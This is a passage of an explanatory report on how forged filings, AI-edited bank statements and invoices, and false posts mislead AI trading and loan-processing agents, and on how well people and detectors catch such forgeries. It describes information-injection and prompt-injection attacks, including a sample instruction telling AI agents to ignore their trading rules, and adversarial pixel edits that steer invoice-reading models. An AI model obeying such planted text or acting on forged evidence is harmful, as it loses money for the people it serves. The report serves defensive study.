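# Forged documents, altered charts and coordinated social media campaigns that mislead AI agents reading financial information

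## What does an AI agent read before it makes a financial decision?

Investors, lenders and companies now use AI agents to read financial information and act on it. An AI agent is a system built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to read and write language. The agent gathers information and then takes an action, such as placing an order or approving a payment. Much of what it reads comes from sources its operator has never dealt with, such as a company's press office, a news site or an anonymous account on X. Some of the people behind these sources have reason to lie. Someone who has bet that a share price will fall gains if agents sell the share, and a borrower gains if a lender's software accepts an inflated bank statement.

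False financial information long predates AI, but an AI agent may act on it before any person has seen it. How easily that happens depends on how information gets from its source to a trade order.

### From source to order

A trading agent is an AI agent that decides whether to buy, sell or hold a financial asset. In this example, the agent's software collects material each morning on Corvane, an invented company that makes industrial pumps. The material includes numbers, such as prices and trading volume, and filings, which are documents that a company must submit to a regulator. In the United States, anyone can download filings from the public database EDGAR. The software also collects news articles, social media posts and perhaps pictures of charts. To read the pictures, the agent needs a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

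The material available to an agent is usually more than its model can use at once, so the software narrows it down. It may use retrieval, which searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to the model, or it may have another model write a summary. The result goes into the context, the material the model is given when it produces an answer. A stranger's post and an audited filing can appear side by side in the context. The difference in their authority is lost unless the software keeps a label showing who issued each one, and a summary can easily drop that label.

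Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built about the simplest trading agent possible: 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each stock the model received recent prices, a set of technical indicators (statistics computed from past prices, such as moving averages), the agent's current position, its buying power and a block of free text for news. It returned an action, a number of shares and two prices at which to close the position automatically, one to take a profit and one to limit a loss. In symbols, the agent is a function

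π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price),

where m is the market data and x is the text. An attacker who cannot touch m may still be able to write into x.

More elaborate agents also keep a memory, where false information can remain for days. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a fictional trade in Nvidia shares. On day 1, an altered headline about an upgrade enters the news feed, and the agent saves to its memory a belief that Nvidia has good prospects. Because of that belief, it buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. A loss triggers a review only on day 9. The agent can place the day 5 order without rereading the headline, so a correction at the source on day 2 would not by itself have stopped that order.

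Besides trading agents, research on false financial information covers forecasting systems and document-processing agents. Forecasting systems read the news and produce a probability or a predicted figure, such as the chance that a central bank raises interest rates. Document-processing agents read loan applications, invoices or payment requests, and approve them, reject them or pass them to a person. An error in document processing can lose money immediately, as when a company pays a fake invoice, whereas a false article can push a forecast ten points off without any money moving.

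### What retail brokers offered in 2026

Several American brokers brought trading agents to ordinary customers in 2026. Public (2026), a New York brokerage, began rolling out agents that run inside its own platform on 31 March. Robinhood (2026), the company behind a popular trading app, opened accounts on 27 May to agents that customers bring from elsewhere, and Interactive Brokers (2026) added a link to Anthropic's Claude on 1 June. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced an agent inside its own app and said over 150,000 customers had accounts for agents. On 21 October Interactive Brokers (2026) announced a mode in which a connected AI submits trades for the client.

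The products differ most in how often they require the customer's approval. The terms below come from the brokers' announcements, Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure*, Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* and Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*.

| Product | Who approves an order | Built-in limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public, Agents | The customer, once, on activating the agent; no alert or confirmation before later transactions | The customer can pause, edit or stop the agent and read a log of its actions |
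| Robinhood, outside agents | The customer, unless they have told the agent to trade without asking | The agent trades only in a separate account, though it can read all the customer's accounts; a notification follows each trade |
| Robinhood, in-app agents | The customer approves each trade by default and can switch this off at any time | The agent can use only the money in a separate account |
| Interactive Brokers, standard mode | The customer reviews and submits every order | The AI can only draft instructions |
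| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | Nobody, order by order; to qualify, the customer first approves at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks | A separate partition that holds only the cash the customer allots; no borrowing, short selling or penny stocks; slowed orders |

Robinhood also lets an agent make purchases with a virtual credit card. The customer sets a spending limit for the card and chooses whether to approve each payment.

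Most of these limits cap the loss, but none of them tests whether what the agent read was true, and the brokers are open about that. Public does not verify the outside news and data that its agents may use. Robinhood states in the small print of its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, that it does not supervise, monitor or audit outside agents. Interactive Brokers does not review what a connected AI produces. Having a customer approve each trade helps little unless the customer checks the source, because a ticker, a quantity and a plausible reason give them little to object to.

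An agent's exposure to false information also depends on what its owner asks it to do. One of Robinhood's sample instructions has the agent buy $100 of a stock whenever the price drops 2% or more in a day. A false post can affect that agent only by moving the price. Another sample has the agent use news, social sentiment and recent prices to make the case for and against a stock, so a false post can enter its reasoning directly. Robinhood's planned add-ons include an $8-a-month feed from an outside company that tracks stories emerging from social media. Two of the three sample instructions in Public's launch announcement have numerical triggers, one a fall in a fund's price and the other an account balance.

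### False evidence and planted instructions

Suppose somebody wants trading agents to sell Corvane. They could publish a post falsely claiming that Corvane's largest customer has cancelled its contract. This is information injection, which means placing false evidence where an agent will read it, without giving the agent any instructions. They could also publish a post telling AI systems to ignore their trading rules and sell Corvane. This is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that an agent reads so that it obeys them instead of its operator.

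A filter can search incoming text for commands that don't belong in a news story, but the report about the cancelled contract contains no command. An agent that reads it and sells is correctly following its operator's rules, using bad evidence. Wang and Saxena give this explanation for why their false reports changed decisions about four and a half times as often as planted instructions did.

The distinction between information injection and prompt injection is less clear in practice than in the definitions. One of the techniques that Wang and Saxena count as information injection gives the agent a few hand-picked indicators and an instruction to decide on those alone. On a strict reading, that instruction makes some of their information attacks partly prompt injection.

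Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can only publish, either from an account on X or Reddit or through a fake press release. The attacker doesn't know the agent's model or prompt and has no access to its code or training data, no brokerage account and no control over a major news outlet. (The hackers behind the 2013 Associated Press hoax could do more, since they posted from the agency's own account.) Wang and Saxena treat their results as a lower bound, on the grounds that an attacker who controlled a trusted outlet would do better.

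The experiment assumes an attacker who has few resources and can only publish text. But it put the false text directly into the agent's context, so it tested how the agent responds to the text without testing whether the text would reach it. In a working product, a post from an unknown account might never reach the agent, especially if the feed passes on only the top few headlines for each stock.

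An attacker can mislead an agent with material that isn't strictly false. The invented report about Corvane's customer is a **false claim**, and a call to either company would expose it. A **true claim presented misleadingly** is harder to catch. Corvane's sales may really have fallen last quarter, as they do every winter, but a post or chart that shows only that quarter suggests a company in trouble, even though every figure in it is accurate. An attacker can also create **many sources that only appear independent**. For example, one person might run forty accounts that all complain of broken pumps, and an agent that looks for corroboration before it trades will find forty matching complaints.

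Wang and Saxena tried versions of all of these. Their multi-source attack, however, presents several sources as agreeing within a single injected item, which falls well short of a campaign in which separate accounts post over days. They also tested fabricated panels of technical indicators, which amount to false claims in numerical form, and vague statements that the mood around a stock had turned. The vague statements are hard to classify because they contain hardly any facts to check.

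### What counts as a successful attack

To test whether a false item, such as a post, changed an agent's decision, researchers compare that decision with a clean baseline, the decision the same agent makes on the same data without the false item. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the false item changes the decision, though definitions differ between studies.

Say the clean baseline for Corvane is "hold". Researchers add the false report about the lost customer, which the attacker hopes will make the agent sell, and run the agent ten times. It holds in four runs, sells in four and buys in two. The attack success rate is 60% if any changed decision counts, and 40% if only a sale counts. The researchers could also report that four of the six changed decisions, or 67%, were the sales the attacker wanted.

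Wang and Saxena count any change in the action or the number of shares, and ignore changes in the two closing prices. They argue that any change is useful to an attacker, who could, for example, bet on a fall before the false news makes the agent sell. The example somewhat weakens their argument, because that attacker loses money if the agent buys instead. Fortunately, they also report the direction of changes separately. In 990 runs with faked events such as takeovers and regulatory actions, the decision changed 543 times (55%). It changed to exactly the action the attacker intended 474 times (48% of all runs). Of the other 69 changes, 60 were planned purchases that bad news turned into "hold", which the attacker would still welcome, and only nine went the wrong way. For these attacks, the choice of definition matters less than it does in the Corvane example.

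Counting any change in the agent's decision as a success can also make an attack look weaker than it is. If the agent was already going to buy, false good news can't change the action, so the trial counts as a success only if the number of shares changes. A study's average therefore depends partly on how many trials began with a decision the attack could change.

Other studies measure at more than one point between the source and the decision. AutoRedTrader is a system that writes fake financial news and revises it based on the agent's reactions. Ren and colleagues report that 69% of its fake items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. The 26.7% figure is the appropriate one to compare with a rate for changed decisions.

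A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a test of an attack must also rule out chance. Wang and Saxena ran their agent 150 times on clean data, at the same low randomness setting they used for the attacks, and the decision never differed from the baseline. Without such a check, we couldn't tell whether some of the six changes in the Corvane example would have happened without the false report. Because the agent is so consistent, ten runs on one stock are close to ten copies of a single observation. Wang and Saxena therefore counted 15 observations instead of 150 for their two strongest attacks, which succeeded in every run on all 15 stocks. The 95% confidence interval for the share of stocks affected is 78% to 100%.

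## How are filings and other financial documents forged?

To mislead an agent, a forger has to make a convincing document and put it where the agent will read it. AI tools have made the first step much easier. But in the best-documented frauds on American investors, the documents were crude and worked because they appeared on EDGAR.

### Four kinds of forgery

A forger can start from a genuine PDF, such as a downloaded bank statement, and replace some of the text. The rest of the document, including the issuer's fonts and layout, stays the same. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, used AI coding agents to do this. Several of the researchers work for Scam.ai, which sells tools for detecting document fraud. They took 47 genuine documents belonging to one consenting person, including bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms,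 and had the agents substitute the identities of three fictitious loan applicants. Some edits failed, but the agents produced 134 altered files. Every amount, date and balance was still genuine, so each fictitious applicant had a real person's financial history.

The traces were mostly contradictions. An account number might end in different digits in a statement's summary and its detailed section, or an applicant might have different taxpayer numbers on two forms. Some pay stubs still had the original owner's name in the PDF's bookmarks. Of the 132 files that reviewers assessed, 23 contained contradictory identifiers, 78 contradicted only another file in the same application, and 31 had no such contradiction. An agent that examined each file separately could have found a mismatch in only about one in six. Ren and colleagues knew about the mismatches and left them in, so a more careful forger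 might leave fewer. But they altered no amounts, and a forger who raises a balance also has to make the statement's arithmetic work.

A forger can alter a scanned or photographed document by repainting one region of the image, such as a name or a total, and leaving the rest unchanged. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators, describes how a user can refine a region over several rounds of instructions to repair visible flaws. Since an image has no bookmarks or embedded fonts to check, the evidence of forgery is in the pixels and the figures. The repainted region may differ from its surroundings in sharpness or compression, and an altered figure may no longer agree with the rest of the page.

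An image generator can also produce the whole document from a description. The only genuine elements are then those the forger copies, such as a logo or a standard layout. Badly drawn small print or a reference number that matches no record may reveal the forgery. Some generators add an invisible watermark, but people can run others on their own computers, outside any company's controls. Several generators accept reference images, which lets a forger produce an invoice, a receipt and a payment screenshot that seem to corroborate one another.

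In April 2026 two Chinese news outlets, Jiemian News and ThePaper, reported on forged company announcements, including a poster announcing a false executive appointment and a statement that a company was dissolving. In their own tests, the outlets also replaced portraits, names and dates on images of identity documents. Wu and colleagues, who summarise the reports, mention no price move or financial loss from either notice. They caution that journalists' tests can't show how common such forgeries are.

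The remaining kind of forgery changes what software reads without changing the visible page. The text that a program extracts from a PDF can differ from the text on the page, for instance because some of it is invisible. Software can look for this difference by reading the page as an image and comparing the result with the extracted text. Web headlines can also contain hidden text.

### Invoices altered to mislead a model

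If a model reads the page as a picture, small changes to the pixels can alter its answer. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Counterfeit Answers* on 1,000 images of real invoice-related documents, each with five questions about its contents. They tried to make a model give a wrong answer of their choice to one question while the page still looked normal to a person.

They attacked two models, Pix2Struct and Donut, which answer questions directly from an image without first converting it to text. If x is the original image and δ is the change, the model receives x + δ, under the condition that

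|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Pixel values run from 0 to 255. When the researchers altered the whole page, the limit ε was 8 for Pix2Struct and 32 for Donut. In a second version, they altered only a small square in the bottom-right corner, with a limit of 96. The square is visible, but a person could take it for a stamp or a logo. The table gives the share of documents where the model's answer exactly matched the chosen one. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count roughly measures its size.

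| Model | Whole page altered | Small square altered |
|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct, 282 million parameters | Nearly 100% | Almost 100% |
| Donut, 176 million parameters | Just under 80% | Under 20% |

Answers to the other questions mostly did not change, so someone who spot-checked a different field would probably notice nothing. Controlling several answers at once was harder. Success against Donut was already close to zero with two chosen answers, while success against Pix2Struct declined more gradually as the number of chosen answers grew.

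These rates are weak evidence about the agents that companies use in 2026. Both models are small and date from 2022 and 2023, and they read these invoices poorly even without an attack. On a scale where 100% means that every answer matches the correct text, Pix2Struct scored 51% and Donut 41%. The attacker also knew everything about the model, including its parameters, and the exact question it would be asked. Pintore and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound, and they leave attacks on unknown models to later work. But a company that uses a model whose parameters anyone can download gives attackers much of this knowledge.

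The chosen answers were also harmless phrases such as "No Answer" and "Retry". The researchers expect the method to work for a false payment amount, but they didn't report testing one. An agent that reads "No Answer" in the total field will probably stop or ask for help, but one that reads a plausible wrong amount may pay it.

### What EDGAR checks

A forged bank statement has to get past one lender, but a false filing on EDGAR, the database run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is available to everyone at once. The SEC checks who is filing much more closely than what they file. Primack (2015) reported in *SEC enables Avon stock scam, and doesn’t seem to care* that the SEC was then receiving about 4,000 filings a day and publishing them automatically. An SEC spokesman told him that EDGAR was "a repository for what is filed, not what is accurate".

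A company needs access codes to file in its own name. But others, such as an investor offering to buy its shares, can legitimately file documents about the company, and EDGAR lists these under the company too. Suppose an unknown firm files an offer for Corvane, the invented pump maker. An agent that downloads everything listed under Corvane will collect the offer along with Corvane's annual report. If the agent's software labels both "source: EDGAR", the label is correct but doesn't show who filed each document.

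The SEC has since tightened access. *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management*, a set of SEC rules adopted in 2024, requires anyone who wants a new account to submit an application with a notarised signature for SEC staff to review. Most companies must name at least two people to manage the account. The applicant must disclose whether the people involved have convictions or bans for breaking securities law, and whether the company is in good standing where it is incorporated. A company that isn't in good standing can still get an account, though staff may ask for more documents.

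Since 15 September 2025, everyone who submits a filing has also had to sign in through Login.gov, the US government's login service, with a password and a second proof such as a code sent by text message. EDGAR users must give Login.gov an email address, but they don't need to provide a passport or driving licence. The login is therefore good evidence that the same person has returned, but much weaker evidence of who that person is. The SEC relies mainly on the notary and on its own staff's review of the application to verify identity.

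None of this establishes that a filing is true. EDGAR's automatic validation can catch a wrong company number, but it can't check whether a takeover offer exists. The SEC can block a filing, or remove a filer's access, if it has reason to believe that a submission is misleading or unauthorised. But a well-written false offer may raise no suspicion until the target company denies it.

A forger who hijacked Corvane's account could do more damage, for example by filing false results in Corvane's name. Under the old system, companies often shared their codes among many people, which made it hard to tell who had submitted a filing. Now the forger would need the personal login of someone Corvane has authorised, as well as the company's filing code. Anyone who claims to have lost access to an account must submit a new application with documents proving their authority over the company.

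The SEC acknowledges that personal logins won't remove every threat. Companies can use security tokens to let their software file automatically. During the consultation, XBRL US, an organisation that promotes data standards for company reports, pointed out that the second proof at login wouldn't stop someone who had obtained those tokens. The SEC limits how long the tokens last.

### The false offers for Avon and Fitbit

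The people behind the false Avon and Fitbit offers didn't need to hijack anything. They opened accounts for companies that didn't exist.

Shortly before noon on 14 May 2015, a firm calling itself PTG Capital filed an offer on EDGAR to buy the cosmetics company Avon for $18.75 a share. The shares had been trading at around $6.50. They rose nearly 15% before the New York Stock Exchange halted trading, according to Primack, and the SEC (2015) later put the rise at 20%. About an hour and a half after the filing appeared, Avon announced that it had received no offer and couldn't confirm that PTG existed.

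The document was carelessly written and twice gave the buyer's name as "TPG Capital", a real investment firm, instead of PTG. Reporters found no trace of PTG, and the phone numbers and addresses for its law firm were false. The offer had already moved the price by then.

The SEC traced the filing to Bulgaria and sued a trader named Nedko Nedev and several companies. It alleged that Nedev had made about $5,000 in extra profit by selling contracts whose value followed Avon's share price. Within three weeks of the hoax, a court froze two accounts holding about $2 million. Nedev was arrested in Bulgaria on criminal charges in March 2016, according to the SEC's *Bulgarian Defendant in Avon Stock Manipulation Action Arrested in Criminal Case* (2016). In 2020, the court ordered him to pay $470,000 after he failed to contest the civil case (SEC, 2020). Two trading firms settled without admitting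 the allegations and agreed to pay $1 million in penalties and about $31,000 in profits and interest. The SEC dropped its claims against PTG and another defendant because both defendants were fictitious.

Robert Murray, a 24-year-old engineer in Virginia, studied the Avon case before he tried a similar scheme with Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. The SEC's complaint (2017) alleged that he applied for an EDGAR account in November 2016 for a sham company called ABM Capital. The application had a fake notary stamp and listed an executive of an unrelated real company as ABM's finance chief. ABM received its login details the same day. When Murray or an accomplice submitted the false offer, EDGAR rejected it because it had the wrong identification number for Fitbit. EDGAR accepted a corrected version five minutes later.

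The offer, at $12.50 a share, became public at 10:59 the next morning. By 11:10, Fitbit's shares had risen just over 10%, from $8.41 to about $9.28. Within the next three minutes, Murray finished selling options he had bought for $887 the day before, and made $3,118. Fitbit denied the offer later that day. The shares closed at $8.86, 5% above their price before the filing, although other news may have contributed.

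Murray went to prison. The SEC's *Mark E. Burns, Robert W. Murray* (2018) announced fraud charges against a second man, Mark Burns. Burns made a profit of about $13,000, according to Business Insider's *The SEC charges a 2nd person for allegedly manipulating Fitbit's stock price*. In a separate case, the SEC alleged that trader Nauman Aly made over $420,000 in less than half an hour from a false filing about another company.

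SEC staff would have more information to check if ABM Capital applied today, but a forged notary stamp might still get past them. Timing is a bigger problem for a trading agent. Fitbit's price peaked eleven minutes after the filing appeared, so an agent told to buy takeover targets could have bought at the peak, hours before a denial reached it. The reporters who doubted the Avon offer began by searching the web for the buyer. An agent could do the same in seconds if its instructions required it.

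An agent that reads the filing later isn't necessarily safer. Senator Charles Grassley (2015) complained to the SEC that the false Avon offer was still on EDGAR on 27 May, thirteen days after the hoax. Avon had issued its denial as a press release, so an agent that searched only filings could have found the offer without the denial.

### Press releases, look-alike websites and uploads

Companies pay newswires to distribute their press releases to news sites, brokers and data feeds. A newswire can check that the sender is entitled to speak for the company, but it generally can't confirm the news itself. A forger who gets past the check on the sender can distribute a false release through the same channel as genuine ones. The defendants in the Avon case had allegedly used a false press release about the insurer Tower Group International in 2014. The SEC said that their two accounts made more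 than $20,000 from it, about four times the alleged profit from Avon. Its announcement didn't say how they had distributed the release.

A look-alike website faces even fewer checks. Anyone can usually register an unused web address that resembles Corvane's without proving a connection to the company, then publish a false announcement there under a copied logo, with no prior review by an editor or regulator. Whether an agent reads the page depends on how its search tool ranks the site, and the agent may accept the page as genuine if it misses a one-letter difference in the address.

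A loan applicant's upload goes straight to the system that makes the decision, so the lender's own checks are the only ones. Encryption and file-integrity checks can show that nobody changed the file after the applicant sent it, but as Pintore and colleagues point out, they don't help if a forger altered the document beforehand. Wu and colleagues cite a figure from Entrust, an identity-verification company, that digital forgeries made up 57% of the document fraud it detected among its customers' checks in the year to August 2024. The figure covers only the fraud that Entrust caught, and it doesn't separate AI-made forgeries from others.

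Invoice fraud can go undetected when an agent checks only the sender. Wu and colleagues describe guidance from a British accountants' institute on schemes in which criminals break into a supplier's correspondence and change the payment instructions. The email comes from the supplier's real account, so the sender's address is correct. Calling the supplier on a number already on file would expose the change.

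## Can people or software tell that a financial document is forged?

In experiments so far, people have been poor at spotting forged financial documents by their appearance, and software has been unreliable. Contradictions between figures or identifiers are a better sign of forgery, but a careful forger can remove many of them.

### What three loan reviewers noticed

Ren and colleagues gave their altered bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms to three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. Each reviewer received one fictitious applicant's documents and a fixed fee of $25 or $30. The researchers did not tell the reviewers that the documents were forged, but asked them to do an ordinary loan review, look for authenticity problems, and mark each document "Clear", "Suspicious" or "Insufficient information", with reasons.

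Of the reviewers' 132 judgements, 115 were "Clear". For the other 17, Ren and colleagues compared the reviewer's reasons with the genuine originals, because a reviewer can be suspicious of something that was already in the original. Fourteen of these (10.6% of all judgements) cited a real trace of the forgery, with 12 marked "Suspicious" and two "Insufficient information".

Reviewers reported contradictions in 14 documents, all involving identifiers that didn't match. They cited an account number that changed within a single document in nine cases, taxpayer numbers that differed between forms in three, and balance letters for an account that didn't match the applicant's brokerage statement in two. They did much better when the contradiction was inside one document, reporting it for 9 of the 23 documents that contradicted themselves but only 5 of the 78 that contradicted only another document.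 They found nothing in the 31 documents without a contradiction.

No reviewer identified a forgery from its appearance. In seven judgements, reviewers complained that transactions looked cropped or that the background was uneven, but the bank's genuine statements look like that too. They suspected three other documents only because of a large transfer, some zero balances and some tax amounts below one dollar, all of which were genuine.

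The study is too small to give a detection rate for the profession. Each of the three reviewers saw a different set of documents, so we can't tell whether a poor result came from a careless reviewer or a difficult set. The test included no genuine documents, so it gives no false-positive rate, the share of genuine items that a check wrongly flags. One reviewer reported a labelling mistake and changed 18 judgements from "Suspicious" to "Clear", more than the 15 "Suspicious" judgements left in the whole study. Only the first author decided which reasons counted as real traces. Several of the authors work at Scam.ai, which sells an alternative to human review. The finding about appearance is probably the most reliable, since anyone with the originals could check it.

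### Pixels, file structure and consistency

Software can look for signs of forgery by examining the page's pixels, the file's internal structure, or the consistency of the document's contents.

A pixel detector searches for a region that doesn't match its surroundings. For example, a camera or scanner leaves faint noise across the whole image, and a pasted number interrupts that noise. The detector can work on a photographed receipt even if it can't read the text. It has much less evidence to detect when a forger changes the text inside a PDF, as in the loan study, because the computer draws the new text the same way as the old.

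A PDF file may still contain evidence of forgery outside the visible page, in its bookmarks, its embedded fonts, the name of the program that made it or sometimes an earlier version of an edited page. No reviewer in the loan study mentioned the name left in the pay stubs' bookmarks, though their PDF viewers may not have displayed it. An unusual file structure is weak evidence of fraud, because a customer who merges two statements into one file also changes its structure. Ren and colleagues mention a system that combines several structural signs with a reading of the page, but its developers evaluated it on medical certificates.

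Consistency checks ignore how the document looks and test whether its contents agree. On a bank statement, for instance,

closing balance = opening balance + deposits − withdrawals.

Suppose an employee of Corvane, the invented pump maker, applies for a loan. The lender wants to see at least $10,000 in savings, and the employee has $3,450.

| | Genuine statement | Closing balance altered | Deposits altered too |
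|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $3,200 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Deposits | $4,100 | $4,100 | $14,100 |
| Withdrawals | $3,850 | $3,850 | $3,850 |
| Closing balance shown | $3,450 | $13,450 | $13,450 |
| Closing balance calculated | $3,450 | $3,450 | $13,450 |

The statement with only the closing balance altered may look perfect, but its totals are off by $10,000, which a program will detect if it reads four numbers correctly. If the forger also raises the deposits, the totals agree, but the statement then contradicts other documents. The employee's pay stub shows $4,100 for the month, and the next statement opens at $3,450. A forger who controls every document in the application can in principle make them all agree, but cannot change the bank's own records, which the lender could ask to see.

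Honest applicants can fail consistency checks too, because they have several accounts or have moved house, or because banks hide different digits of an account number on different documents. Ren and colleagues suggest comparing identifiers across an application, but they didn't measure how many genuine applications this would flag.

Somebody also has to write the checks for each type of document. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Schmidberger and colleagues, who fine-tuned LLMs to write plausibility rules as executable code. The balance equation above could be one such rule. Code applies a rule the same way every time, and staff can read the rule before they rely on it. But it checks only the relationships that the person or LLM who wrote it included, and a misread digit can make a genuine statement fail.

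### Receipts with one altered number

In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors find a small AI-made edit. They had one of two AI image editors replace a single number in each of 4,061 images of genuine receipts and forms, typically altering 0.9% of the image. They then ran three detectors, without further training, on 812 of the forgeries and their 812 originals.

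The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen forgery than to a randomly chosen genuine document. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The last column gives the score each detector's developers reported on an earlier test.

| Detector | Type | AUC on AIForge-Doc | AUC on an earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
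| TruFor | Pixel detector for images in general | 0.751 | 0.96 |
| DocTamper | Pixel detector trained on edited documents | 0.563 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose model asked whether a number was altered | 0.509 | None given |

DocTamper was trained on conventional edits, in which someone copies or pastes text and leaves a seam or a duplicated patch. An AI editor instead generates new pixels to fit the surroundings. TruFor was better at finding the altered area than its overall score suggests, with an AUC of 0.916 when Wu, Zhou and colleagues scored it pixel by pixel. It often detected a local trace without confidently classifying the whole image as forged, and the researchers think recalibrating it could close much of the gap.

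GPT-4o scored no better than chance, but that doesn't show that language models can't find contradictions. Of the 1,696 forgeries made from one collection of English receipts, 1,388 had a changed digit in a phone number or address, and usually nothing else on a receipt contradicts a wrong phone number. The version tested also dates from November 2024. Newer general-purpose models still have trouble locating the edited area. *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (2026) measured how well the area each system marked matched the area that was altered. On documents, GPT-5.4 scored 7.3%, TruFor scored 23.4%, and a new system that lets a model use 22 forensic tools scored 36.5%.

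The model that made a forgery has no special ability to recognise it. In *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), researchers used OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to alter totals, dates and transaction numbers on more than 3,000 receipts and forms. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, the model classified its own forgeries as genuine nearly 85% of the time. People correctly identified the fakes 50.1% of the time.

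### Receipts generated from nothing

Detection was far more successful in *GPT4o-Receipt*. The fakes were complete receipts from OpenAI's image generator, and many contained sums that didn't add up. Zhang and colleagues mixed 935 of these with 300 genuine receipts. They asked five general-purpose models to check each receipt's appearance, arithmetic and facts, such as whether the address was plausible, and then decide whether AI had made it. Thirty people also rated how realistic the receipts looked from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or below as a verdict of "fake".

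| Judge | Fakes caught | Genuine receipts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| People, from realism ratings | 77.0% | 12.0% |

Grok 4's 99.9% does not show that it can detect fakes, because it called almost every receipt fake. Claude reported finding a wrong sum in 97.2% of the fakes, Gemini in 85.9%, and Llama 4 Scout, which missed most of the fakes, in only 10.4%. No one had separately marked which sums were wrong, so these figures rely on the models' own readings.

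The people saw a bigger difference in realism between fake and genuine receipts than any model did, but they were worse at identifying the fakes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to arithmetic errors, which a person can't see by looking at the typeface. The comparison is unfair to the people, though, because the researchers asked them only about appearance, and the median time they spent on each image was 14 seconds. An accounts clerk who checked the sums with a calculator might do much better.

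A forger could correct the sums before submitting a receipt. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect by discarding every detection that depended on arithmetic alone. Their scores imply that Claude's catch rate would fall from 97% to about 86%, Gemini's from 81% to about 73% and GPT-5 Nano's from 53% to about 35%. The better models could still use other evidence, such as a placeholder address or goods that the shop wouldn't sell. The researchers acknowledge that detection would be much harder if the forger corrected those too, as a forger who fixed the sums might.

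### Checking appearance and logic together

Since each kind of evidence can disappear, developers have started to combine them. In *DocShield*, Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list visual flaws and logical contradictions, compare the two lists and then decide whether an image is forged. Most of the team work for Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. On their own collection of images, which includes signs and a baseball card as well as documents, the model was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy fell to 82.6% without the logical check and to 87.3% without the visual check, so the logical check contributed more.

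DocShield also identified 98.8% of the forgeries in a set of altered receipts called T-SROIE, but that figure needs care. Zeng and colleagues report both accuracy and F1, a score that combines the share of forgeries caught with the share of flags that are correct. If a is the accuracy, every model's scores on T-SROIE fit the equation

F1 = 2a / (1 + a).

When every image in a test is forged, a program that calls everything a forgery scores 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.9% on T-SROIE, but the areas it marked overlapped with the altered areas by only 0.2% on average. DocShield's overlap was 9.1%, so it also mostly marked the wrong places.

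*Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (Koltsov and Vatolin, 2026) describes a similar combination that came third in an international competition. A pixel detector proposes suspicious regions, one vision-language model screens them, and a second looks for contradictions in meaning that leave no trace in the pixels. A logical check can't help when a forgery contains no contradictions, and Zeng and colleagues list visually flawless, consistent forgeries among the cases that DocShield misses. DocShield also wrongly flags some genuine images that are blurred or have a chaotic layout, as photographed receipts might easily be.

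### Why a good score may not carry over

A detector trained on one generator's forgeries may learn flaws specific to that generator. In *AIForge-Doc*, TruFor had an AUC of 0.778 on forgeries made with Google's editor and 0.521 on those made with Ideogram's. The Ideogram figure comes from only 85 forgeries and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.447 to 0.597, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Beyond Natural Images*. They selected 545 existing photographs of documents, such as books, receipts and tickets, and 545 of ordinary scenes. They passed both groups through the same image generators at the same settings, then tested six published detectors. The average AUC was about seven points lower on documents than on scenes, on a 100-point scale. When each detector was set to wrongly flag 5% of the genuine images, the one that caught the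 most, DDA, found 73% of the generated scenes and 59% of the generated documents.

The 59% is an average. DDA caught between 23% and 95% of the generated documents, depending on the generator and its settings. Fu and colleagues also found that the traces were concentrated in small parts of a document, especially where there was a lot of text. Many detectors examine only the centre of an image, which on a receipt or form may be mostly blank paper.

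Findings about detection can become outdated as image generators improve. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) attributes older detectors' poor performance on GPT-Image-2 images to the images' cleaner textures and fewer low-level flaws. The paper's own detector reached 95.77% accuracy on these images, so detectors can catch up with a new generator. Zhang and colleagues expect wrong sums to become a less useful sign of forgery as generators improve. All of their fakes came from one company's models.

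A forgery may also differ from the images used to test the detector. *A Multi-Domain Benchmark for Detecting AI-Generated Text-Rich Images* (2026), which covers images made by GPT-Image-2, found that detectors that did well on one category of image often failed on others, and that JPEG compression severely affected the strongest detector. Phones and messaging apps routinely compress images.

The results on individual generators are not fully independent, because Simiao Ren of Scam.ai is an author of the loan study, *AIForge-Doc*, *GPT4o-Receipt* and *When the Forger Is the Judge*. Fu and colleagues, who work mainly at a Chinese university and the technology company Baidu, used different documents and detectors and also found that pixel detectors perform poorly on documents.

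### What an agent does with a forged document

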